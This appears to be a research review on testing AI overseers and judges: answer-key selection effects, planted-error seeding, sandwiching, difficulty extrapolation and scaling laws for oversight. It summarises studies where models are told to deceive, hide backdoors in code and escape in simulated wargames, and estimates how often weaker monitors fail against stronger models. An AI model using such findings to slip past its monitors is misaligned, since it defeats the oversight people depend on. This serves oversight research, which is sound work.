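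Undisclosed errors affect the count of false alarms, and they can also distort the share of errors that the judges appear to find, which was about 60%. The rule for polygraph confessions applies here, with *r* as the ratio of the disclosure rate for errors an AI judge would catch to the rate for errors it would miss. If *r* is 2, 60:40 odds of a catch among disclosed errors correspond to 30:40 odds among all errors, so the judges find only 43% of them.

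No one has measured *r* for these papers. It is probably above 1, because an error that is easy for a judge to see should also be easier for a reader to see. It could be close to 1 if authors mostly find their mistakes by other means, such as discovering that a result contradicts a later one. Authors missed all 109 errors at least once, so these aren't obvious blunders.

### When the judges write their own answer key

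Some testers let the overseers decide most of the answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 AI judges, made from ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects.

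When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority's verdict as the ground truth. This settled 553 items, 429 of them unanimously. The researchers resolved the other 47 by hand.

The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, but this method could not have produced a figure much below 90%. Every judge is automatically right about the 429 unanimous items, and at least 90% of the judges are right about each of the 124 others. Even if every judge had been wrong about all 47 remaining items, average accuracy would have been at least

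(429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600 = 90.1%.

The 96.5% figure implies that the judges averaged between about 60% and 82% on the 47 items that people settled. That range isn't a fair estimate of their accuracy on ordinary items either, because the judges disagreed most on these 47.

The 60 judges were also far from independent, since each of the ten models accounted for six of them. Suppose one model is right about an item in all six versions and the other nine models are wrong in all of theirs. The 54 mistaken judges are exactly 90% of the total, so their verdict becomes the ground truth, and the one model that was right is marked wrong six times.

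Such cases are probably rare in this study, because the judges had the reference answer to each question and mostly had to say whether two answers matched. The study was also mainly meant to compare judges with one another, and a wrong label on a unanimous item changes all their scores equally. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that using the judges' consensus weakens their findings about accuracy.

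The method would be much riskier without reference answers, because judges that share a blind spot could all agree on a wrong answer. A tester could look for such errors by having experts check a random sample of the items on which the judges agreed. If the experts checked 100 of the 553 and found no wrong labels, probably less than 4% of the labels would be wrong.

### Should testers leave out disputed items?

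Some items that experts can't agree on have no clear answer, and scoring an overseer on them would be unfair. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues studied the marking of calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students, which they describe as a setting with no single ground-truth label. Two teachers can reasonably give different marks for the same half-finished answer, so insisting on one correct mark would count some reasonable judgements as errors.

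But experts also disagree for other reasons. The referees who split over problem 1 agreed that the mathematics was correct, so a tester who asked only about correctness would have had no dispute to resolve. Those who split over problem 8 didn't know whether the missing step could be proved, but they knew the solution hadn't proved it, so an overseer asked whether the proof was complete should have said no.

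The most important disputes for testing an overseer are those in which one expert has seen a flaw that another missed, for example after both independently read the same proof.

| Chance that each expert notices the flaw | Both notice | Only one notices | Neither notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

A tester who drops disputed proofs will keep 81% of the proofs with obvious flaws as examples of bad work, but only 4% of those with the subtlest flaws. If the overseer also misses subtle flaws more often, this difference creates the positive covariance that inflates a known-answer score. Worse, 64% of the proofs with the subtlest flaws enter the answer key as correct, so an overseer that noticed one of these flaws would be marked as making a false rejection.

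Experts can settle disputes instead of dropping the disputed items. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. Wherever possible, two experts marked each problem's solutions independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The six possible marks ran from 0 to 1 and included 0.9 for a proof that is essentially complete but leaves small gaps in the explanation. This let the researchers keep the kind of proof that Barkallah and colleagues dropped.

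When two experts disagree about whether an item has a flaw, a third can do more than cast a deciding vote. If the expert who found the flaw has written it down, the third only has to judge whether it is real, which is usually easier than finding it. If the third expert always judges correctly, the answer key will record 36% of the subtlest flaws instead of 4%. The other 64% will still be missing because neither of the first two experts found them, so there was no dispute to settle.

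Settling disputes takes longer as the work gets harder. Gonzalez and colleagues' 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours on their proofs, about 45 minutes each. First Proof's referees may have needed a day and a half. For some disputes, such as the one over problem 8, getting a third opinion could become a research project.

A tester who can't do this can still report how many items were dropped and how much they could change the measured accuracy. Suppose an overseer gives the right verdict on 15 of the 16 proofs in FirstProofGradingBench, an accuracy of 94%. If we assume nothing about the 13 proofs that Barkallah and colleagues dropped after setting aside Momus, its accuracy on all 29 could be anywhere from 52% to 97%.

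## Can planted errors or weaker overseers stand in for the hardest cases?

Experts can't write a reliable answer key for items that are too hard for them. A tester can instead plant an error in an answer, so that the tester knows of at least one flaw however hard the rest is to check. A tester can also give a weaker overseer items that are too hard for it but not for an expert. The first method assumes that planted errors resemble naturally occurring ones, and the second assumes that a weaker overseer behaves as a more capable one would on harder items.

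### A randomised trial with altered answers

In his 2023 talk, Leike described a way to test reviewers with planted errors, which he credited to a colleague:

1. The tester takes a real request to an AI system, along with the system's answer.
2. A person or an AI model adds a flaw to a copy of the answer. Removing a flaw would also work, but is usually harder.
3. Each reviewer sees either the original or the altered copy, chosen at random, and never both.
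4. The reviewer tries to say which version it is or, better, to find the added flaw.
5. Some reviewers work alone, and others have help, such as an AI model's list of possible problems.

Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 100 originals and 70 of 100 altered copies. Because the versions were randomly assigned, the added flaws must have caused about 40 of those 70 rejections, allowing for sampling error. If the gap widens from 40 to 55 rejections when reviewers have help, the help makes them better at detecting such flaws.

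The tester doesn't need to know whether the original answers were right, so the trial works even on frontier items. But it can't measure false rejections, because some of the 30 rejected originals may have been wrong. The gap also understates how often reviewers notice the added flaw, since they would have rejected some of the altered copies even without it.

Asking reviewers to name the flaw avoids the second problem and stops an overseer from scoring well just by rejecting many items. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review digital circuit designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41% of them.

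A member of Leike's audience objected that reviewers might detect the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that the flaws should resemble natural ones and that removing other clues could be difficult. An AI assistant might recognise the kind of text a model produces when asked to add a flaw. A tester could check for this by also making harmless edits to some answers. If reviewers reject those answers more often than untouched ones, they are partly reacting to the editing.

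Leike suggested that the model adding the flaws should be as strong as the one helping the reviewers, so that the helper can understand them. Even then, he conceded, the flaws might look unnatural to a model that can predict its own mistakes. People are not necessarily better at planting flaws. When someone asked whether the planted flaws in an earlier summarization experiment had been less subtle than the AI's own, Leike replied that people tend to add flaws that are not hard to find.

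### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Software engineers have long planted errors in programs to estimate how many bugs remain, a method called error seeding. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, credit the method to Mills and show how to calculate confidence limits for its estimates.

Suppose a tester plants *S* errors and reviewers catch *s* of them, along with *n* natural errors. Let *N* be the unknown total number of natural errors. If reviewers catch both kinds at the same rate, then *n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, and so

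*N* = *nS*/*s*.

For example, if reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 40 × 100/80, or 50, so they have apparently missed ten.

But suppose that reviewers catch only 40% of natural errors. The program then contains 100 of them, and the reviewers have missed 60. The tester sees exactly the same figures in both cases. In general,

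errors actually missed / errors apparently missed = odds of catching a planted error / odds of catching a natural error.

In the example, the reviewers' odds of catching an error are 4:1 for planted errors and 2:3 for natural ones, so they have missed six times as many errors as the tester thinks.

With 80 of 100 planted errors caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 71% to 87%, so the estimated total is 46 to 56 natural errors. Planting more errors would only narrow this range around 50, but the true number is 100.

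Testers can use bugs they already know about instead of planting artificial ones. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* gives an example in which a company knows of 20 bugs and outside testers report 20, four of which are on the company's list. The outside testers have therefore found 20% of the known bugs. If they find unknown bugs at the same rate, their 20 reports imply a total of 100 bugs.

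Relying on known bugs creates a selection effect, because somebody has already found every one of them. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, which each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 50 bugs, and 41 of those are found by both. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 50 × 50/41, or about 61 bugs, although there are 100. Two AI judges that share blind spots would likewise lead a developer to underestimate the number of errors.

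### Are planted errors as hard to catch?

Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are hard to collect. *Tricky²* (2026), which presents a set of faulty programs, describes errors that language models make by themselves as more realistic. It uses planted errors anyway, because the origin of faulty code is often unclear and much code is not open to researchers.

Mahmud's circuit designs provide the clearest evidence that planted errors can be too easy. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had one version with a bug a language model made while writing the code and another with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. In 504 reviews of each kind, the 12 AI reviewers missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the planted one nine times (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both cases.

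The seeding formula, applied to these results, estimates a total of about 485 real bugs. The reviewers caught 476, which would mean they missed nine, but they actually missed 28. Mahmud suggests that a planted change alters one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right.

This is a good comparison because a simulator had established which designs were faulty, so the real bugs weren't limited to those a reader had noticed. However, six apparent bugs in the wider collection turned out to be quirks of the simulator, and they had made up half of all the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss. The designs were also much easier than frontier items, since the best reviewers judged about 97% of them correctly. The gap could be larger or smaller on harder work.

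In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in scientific papers. They used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers, and their best review system caught over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. But when it reviewed papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors, its reviews matched the stated error in only 16% of cases, or 26% by a looser standard.

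Planting explains at most part of this difference. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match to the system's findings. In one case, the authors reported a flaw in Lemma 9 and the system had questioned the lemma's proof, but the stricter standard counted this as a miss. The 70% figure also excludes less central contradictions, which the system caught less often.

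Still, there is good reason to expect planted errors in long documents to be easier to catch than natural ones. The rest of the document was written to fit the original passage, so an overseer who doesn't understand the subject may still notice that the edited version doesn't fit. When Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 of the planted contradictions, the readers thought 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model tends to reason consistently from an early error, so its natural mistakes leave fewer of these clues.

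The catch rate also depends on which model plants the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), another set of scientific papers with planted errors, AI reviewers had more trouble identifying errors planted by GPT-5 than errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either GPT-5 made subtler errors, or it was better at discarding the easy ones before the test. A tester could therefore change an overseer's score considerably by using a different model to plant the errors.

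The mix of errors matters as well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, with equal numbers of each type, although some types are probably much more common than others in real papers. The proposed remedy is to apply the seeding formula to each type separately. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, the tester assumes that there are ten times as many natural errors of that type as the reviewers found. This doesn't work for errors that no reviewer catches, as happened with seven of the 100, because there could be any number of them in the papers.

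*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a way to make the density of errors more realistic. The researchers spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper, four per copy, instead of putting them all in one. They graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but caution that a "subtle" citation error may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one.

### Evidence from ordinary software

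Not all studies of ordinary software suggest that planted errors are too easy. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. Researchers made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before failing. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were roughly comparable.

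However, some errors were harder to find than others, even within a single type. Planting an error also occasionally corrected a natural one. A tester could do the same to a frontier item without knowing it, since nobody knows what was already wrong with the item.

Planted errors can even be harder to catch than natural ones. A fault sometimes corrupts a value inside a program without affecting the final output, so anyone who checks only the output will miss it. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) found that, in tests of small units of code, this almost never happened with real bugs but was much more common with planted ones.

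A planted error can also behave like a natural one without looking natural. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) used four tools to plant faults in Java programs with known bugs. They counted a planted fault as behaving like a real bug if both made exactly the same tests fail. By this standard, the tools reproduced 65%, 76%, 61% and 10% of the real bugs. The tool that reproduced 10% had learned from about 787,000 bug fixes, but it also planted far fewer faults than the others.

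These percentages measure how often at least one planted fault matched a real bug, not how often a typical planted fault did. Ojdanic and colleagues also tested programs by running them, so a fault's appearance made no difference. Appearance may matter a great deal when an overseer judges code or an argument by reading it.

Some evidence also suggests that matching the content of natural errors isn't enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial mistakes that included nearly all of those the models made naturally, but the models still did not learn to correct their own mistakes. That experiment was about training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests.

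### OpenAI's inserted and natural bugs

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of each one. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

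The team tested CriticGPT on some of these inserted bugs and on natural bugs that contractors had noticed during ordinary work. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch, the opposite of what Mahmud found. But the contractors had made the inserted bugs difficult on purpose, and the team points out that every natural bug in the comparison had already been caught once.

Other results suggest that contractors had missed many natural problems. The team ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with its help agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without help, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers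 only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, a set of bugs that people had noticed did not represent all of ChatGPT's mistakes.

Training on inserted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out types of error that contractors rarely inserted. As a result, it did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. A planted-error test would overrate an overseer like this.

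McAleese and colleagues also tried natural bugs in much harder code. They generated many solutions to competitive programming problems, then ran tests to find one that worked and one that didn't. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. They did much worse as the problems got harder, and an early AI critic did not help significantly. The team could use natural errors that were hard to see only because tests could show which solution was correct.

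### Planting errors in frontier items

A catch rate on planted errors applies to frontier items only if the overseer catches planted errors as often as the natural errors in those items. That is doubtful if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers overlook. A bug that a contractor inserts in an afternoon has not been filtered in this way, so it is probably easier to catch.

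In a more demanding proposed exercise, one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the hidden errors are harder to catch than natural ones, the overseer's catch rate will underestimate how often it catches natural errors. If they are easier, the rate will still be too high. The exercise alone can't show which is true.

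To test the assumption, a developer could plant errors in difficult work, record the overseer's verdicts, and wait for natural errors to be discovered by other means, such as a counterexample. If the overseer had caught 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, the assumption would be false. Similar rates would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the natural errors that are discovered may be easier to catch than those that never are.

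### Overseers who know less than the tester

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, in which an AI model knows more about a task than its supervisors but less than the experts who check their work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives Cotra's example of people without medical training who try to get reliable medical advice from a model. They aren't allowed to consult doctors or medical texts. Doctors then judge the result, and the supervisors revise their method and try again. The aim is to find an oversight method that works the first time, without the doctors.

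Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. One group had questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and five minutes to answer each one. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

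| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Participants with the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than the people or the model did alone, which was encouraging in 2022. But the participants were often wrong when they felt sure. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, which the participants could not have known without the answer key.

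The experiment was also easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, although Bowman and colleagues found little sign of improvement. The team also excluded two participants, one from each group, because they had outperformed the model and so did not fit the design, which the team acknowledges made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

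Sandwiching lets a tester use items that have known answers but are still hard for the overseer, and the errors in them can be natural. To apply the results to frontier items, the tester has to assume that a method that helps non-experts oversee expert work will also help experts oversee work that is beyond everyone. The LessWrong post *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* describes this as a hope.

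The assumption could fail because the non-experts lack only knowledge that other people have already written down. A model can learn that knowledge in training, and the supervisor only has to extract it. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web. On a frontier item, the model may have had no correct answer to learn from.

Sandwiching also keeps the original selection effect, but at a higher level of expertise. Experts must still be able to judge the items, which excludes those on which experts share a blind spot. Similarly, Leike considered sandwiching less general than planting errors because it needs experts whom the tester can trust.

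A tester could check the assumption with several levels of expertise. Undergraduates might oversee work that graduate students can judge, while graduate students oversee work that only specialists can judge. If a method helped the undergraduates but not the graduate students, we would have little reason to expect it to help specialists with work beyond their ability. If it helped both groups equally, the case for relying on it would be stronger, though it would still be untested on specialists.

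### Using research that is already finished

Bowkis and colleagues want to extend sandwiching to fuzzy tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies. Domain experts would supply the ground truth for work that non-experts find hard to judge. These tasks would resemble safety research more than multiple-choice questions do, but the experts' verdicts could still be wrong.

Their other proposal is to use research finished after an AI model's training data ends. This partly avoids the problem, because later discoveries may have corrected the experts. For example, we can now correctly score a nineteenth-century judgement about the luminiferous aether.

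Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and interim documents from a finished project, then comparing how well agents and people continue it. They also suggest having non-experts use AI agents to tackle finished research problems, while researchers vary how the teams are organised and how they review their work. Neither proposal has results yet.

Fewer suitable problems exist for newer models, because less research has been published since their training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues point out that testers could use older, weaker models, for which there is more material. The results would then describe overseers that developers no longer use. A model with web access might also find the published answer, so testers would have to restrict its searches.

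Even with a model that has never seen the answers, the tester must assume that settled questions resemble open ones. Researchers may have settled some questions sooner because the evidence was easier to check, in which case the overseer's score will overstate its accuracy on open questions. A developer could test this by recording an overseer's verdicts on open questions and scoring them as the answers arrive. If the overseer did worse on questions that took longer to settle, it would probably do worse still on those still open. Such a test could take years, and by then the developer would probably be using a different overseer.

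## Can accuracy on hard cases be extrapolated from easier ones?

Planted errors and weaker overseers both give a tester hard items to score. A third approach tries to do without such items. The tester measures how an overseer's accuracy falls as items get harder, and assumes that it goes on falling in the same way on items that nobody can score. There are three steps:

1. The tester gives every item a number for its difficulty, including the frontier items.
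2. The tester scores the overseer on the known-answer items and fits a curve of accuracy against difficulty.
3. The tester extends the curve to the difficulty of the frontier items and reads off a predicted accuracy.

The usual curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, a student of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

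1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The probability of a correct answer is close to 1 when the question is far too easy for the student, 0.5 when ability and difficulty are equal, and close to 0 when the question is far too hard. Questions can also differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains.

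To apply this to oversight, we replace the student with an overseer and the question with an output to judge. For one overseer, the curve becomes

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *m*))),

where *d* is the item's difficulty, *m* is the difficulty at which accuracy reaches 50%, and *s* is how steeply accuracy falls.

### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose an overseer is 97% accurate at difficulty level 1, 94% at level 2 and 88% at level 3, and nobody knows the answers to harder items. A logistic curve with *s* = 0.746 and *m* = 5.67 fits these figures almost perfectly.

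But exam designers know that students can guess, so they often give the curve a floor. An overseer that can only pass or fail an output would be right half the time by tossing a coin, which suggests

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *m*))).

With *s* = 0.80 and *m* = 4.46, this curve fits just as well.

| Difficulty level | Measured accuracy | Curve falling towards 0 | Curve falling towards 50% |
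|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | unknown | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | unknown | 62% | 70% |
| 6 | unknown | 44% | 61% |
| 7 | unknown | 27% | 56% |

The first curve describes an overseer that is misled on the hardest items. Wrong outputs look right to it and right ones look wrong, so a developer would be right more often by reversing its verdicts. The second curve describes an overseer that guesses when items are too hard for it to judge.

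Scoring more items at levels 1 to 3 would hardly help to choose between the two curves, because they differ there by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A tester could also hide the level 3 results and try to predict them from levels 1 and 2. This check would expose some bad curves, but both of these would pass, predicting 88% and 89%.

The choice of curve matters little for a short extrapolation but much more for a longer one. The predictions differ by two points one level beyond the data and by 29 points at level 7.

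Other floors are possible too. If only 20% of the hardest outputs are right, an overseer that passes everything it can't judge will be 20% accurate on them, and one that rejects everything it can't judge will be 80% accurate. The second overseer's accuracy might fall and then rise, which neither curve allows. Fitting separate curves to the false acceptance and false rejection rates would avoid confusing a change in the overseer with a change in the mix of outputs.

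The three measured figures may also be too high. If, at every level, a tester is twice as likely to settle an item the overseer judged correctly as one it judged incorrectly, the overseer's true odds of being right are half the measured odds. Its accuracy at levels 1 to 3 would then be 94%, 89% and 79%, and the first curve's prediction for level 5 would fall from 62% to 45%.

### Are failing graders guessing or misled?

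In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the logistic curve to 17 AI graders. Each grader compared students' answers to science questions with a reference answer and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". The team then sorted the students' answers into five equal groups by how hard they were to grade.

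Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. In one of the two datasets, the five graders the team describes in detail were 2% to 17% accurate on the hardest group, below the 20% expected from choosing labels at random. These graders therefore seem more misled than uncertain.

However, the team estimated difficulty from the graders' own mistakes, so the hardest group consists of answers that most of them got wrong. An answer mislabeled in the key would also land there, because good graders would be marked wrong on it. Difficulty estimates from one half of the graders correlated at 0.79 with those from the other half, so chance alone can't explain the grouping. But a faulty key would cause both halves to be marked wrong on the same answers.

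As the answers got harder to grade, the graders more often chose "partially correct" for answers that belonged under other labels. They also marked many hard, partially correct answers as fully correct. Random guessing would not produce this pattern. The second mistake is more worrying for oversight because it resembles false acceptance.

Graders whose accuracy fell steeply in one dataset tended to show a steep fall in the other (correlation 0.84), which is more encouraging for extrapolation. If steepness is a fairly stable trait of an overseer, a tester could estimate it on one kind of work and apply the estimate to another. But both datasets consist of short science answers, so they are a weak test of whether steepness carries over between different kinds of work.

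### Real curves can bend

The best-known use of such curves in AI is a capability measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and fits a logistic curve to an AI system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

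Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted success better on held-out data.

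A tester who had only the tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes would see hardly any increase in difficulty with length, and so would badly overestimate success on a five-hour task. An overseer's accuracy could likewise stay nearly flat as cases get harder, then fall steeply.

Agreement between two curves can also be misleading. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a logistic curve with an exponential one, using Project Euler's well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves rank the AI models in much the same order and give similar time horizons. But the paper calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" because it doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. Without such a description, the curves' agreement within the data gives little reason to trust either one beyond it.

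METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), acknowledges the same difficulty in forecasting time horizons by date. The early part of a curve that will eventually level off looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so forecasters can't tell from the data whether or when progress will slow.

### How hard is an item that nobody can score?

Even with the right curve, the tester can't reliably predict accuracy on the frontier items without knowing where they belong on it. In the example, predicted accuracy on the first curve is 62% at level 5 and 44% at level 6, so a tester who puts a level 6 item at level 5 will predict 62% instead of 44%.

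Item response theory can't estimate an item's difficulty without the ground truth, because it infers difficulty from who judged the item correctly. The tester has to estimate it from the item's visible features instead. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tested this approach on tasks from 17 benchmarks. On benchmarks the prediction method had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was only 0.225, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Task length alone gave 0.101.

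Human ratings of difficulty may not help much when the overseer is an AI model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, calculated question difficulty from thousands of AI models' results, then compared it with measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero, and they were inconsistent. Questions with more reasoning steps were harder for models in one set of mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.49) but not in another (−0.08).

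Another approach is to rate what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used such ratings to predict whether AI systems would succeed. The predictions distinguished successes from failures less well on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, but the predicted chances of success were still about right on average. The paper attributes the decline mainly to a lack of varied data, which researchers could fix.

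All three studies concern how hard a problem is to solve. Predicting how hard an answer is to check could be easier or harder than predicting that, and anyone testing overseers would need to find out which.

### Scaling laws for oversight

A related approach extrapolates from weaker AI systems to stronger ones instead of from easy items to hard ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning:

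Guard's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

This is the same logistic curve, with the opponent's skill in place of the item's difficulty. A Guard wins half the time against a Houdini with the same rating, and 1 time in 11 against one rated 400 points higher.

The team then related each model's skill at a game to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is able enough to play properly, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helps. Models showed all three stages in a simple counting game.

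The main results come from four more complicated games. The last column gives the projected chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Join four other villagers in voting out a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
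| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guesses at random wins 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins in the other three games.

These figures also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of three checks, each with an 80% chance of success, would have a 51% chance of succeeding overall. The team calculated the number of checks that works best in each game.

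The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. No Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it, so the figures in the table are extrapolations. They also assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line, although in the team's theory it eventually levels off. The true success rates will be lower than projected if Guards level off first and higher if Houdinis do.

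Backdoor Code shows why extrapolating a straight line can mislead. More capable Houdinis won more often only because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked. Guards were no worse at spotting a working fault when a more capable model had written it. Since the share of working faults can't exceed 100%, this advantage must run out, and the line should then flatten unless more capable models also learn to hide faults better.

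Encouragingly, within the range of the data, models improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. But the games are much simpler than real oversight, and the team had to instruct the models to deceive. In Wargames, another AI model decided whether the escape had succeeded, so even the answer key depended on an AI's judgement.

The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Developers could now test the study's straight-line projections by having the same Guards face much more capable Houdinis, though only in games whose outcomes somebody can determine.

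### Training on easy items is a different question

Researchers also use "easy-to-hard generalisation" to mean training a model on easy items with reliable labels and seeing how well it does on hard ones. They do this to produce a better model when hard items are too difficult to label, whereas extrapolating a score is a way to estimate how good an existing overseer is.

An optimistic early result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions in three conditions: without training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard ones. "Training" here could mean as little as putting ten solved examples in the prompt. Their measure was

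share of gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained).

In tests on science, mathematics and general knowledge, training a model on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard questions did. For example, if a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions produced 80% of the improvement. Training on easy questions could even work better than training on hard ones when hard questions cost twice as much to label, or when their labels contained twice as many mistakes.

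The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On a test of college science and mathematics questions, examples from US eighth-grade science (age about 13) recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third grade (age about 8) recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues think the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, and that a few easy examples were enough to bring it out. This would explain how third-grade questions could help models answer college physics questions. But it gives less reason for optimism about frontier items, where a model may lack the relevant knowledge.

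Kordi and colleagues challenged the result using a finer scale of difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal bands by difficulty, which they calculated from other models' results. They then trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped mostly on bands of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training.

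The two studies are partly compatible. Hase and colleagues also saw a decline across wide gaps in difficulty, and they mostly defined difficulty by human standards. Because what is hard for humans barely correlates with what is hard for models, their "hard" sets probably included many questions that were easy for the models. Kordi and colleagues argue that this made earlier results look too good.

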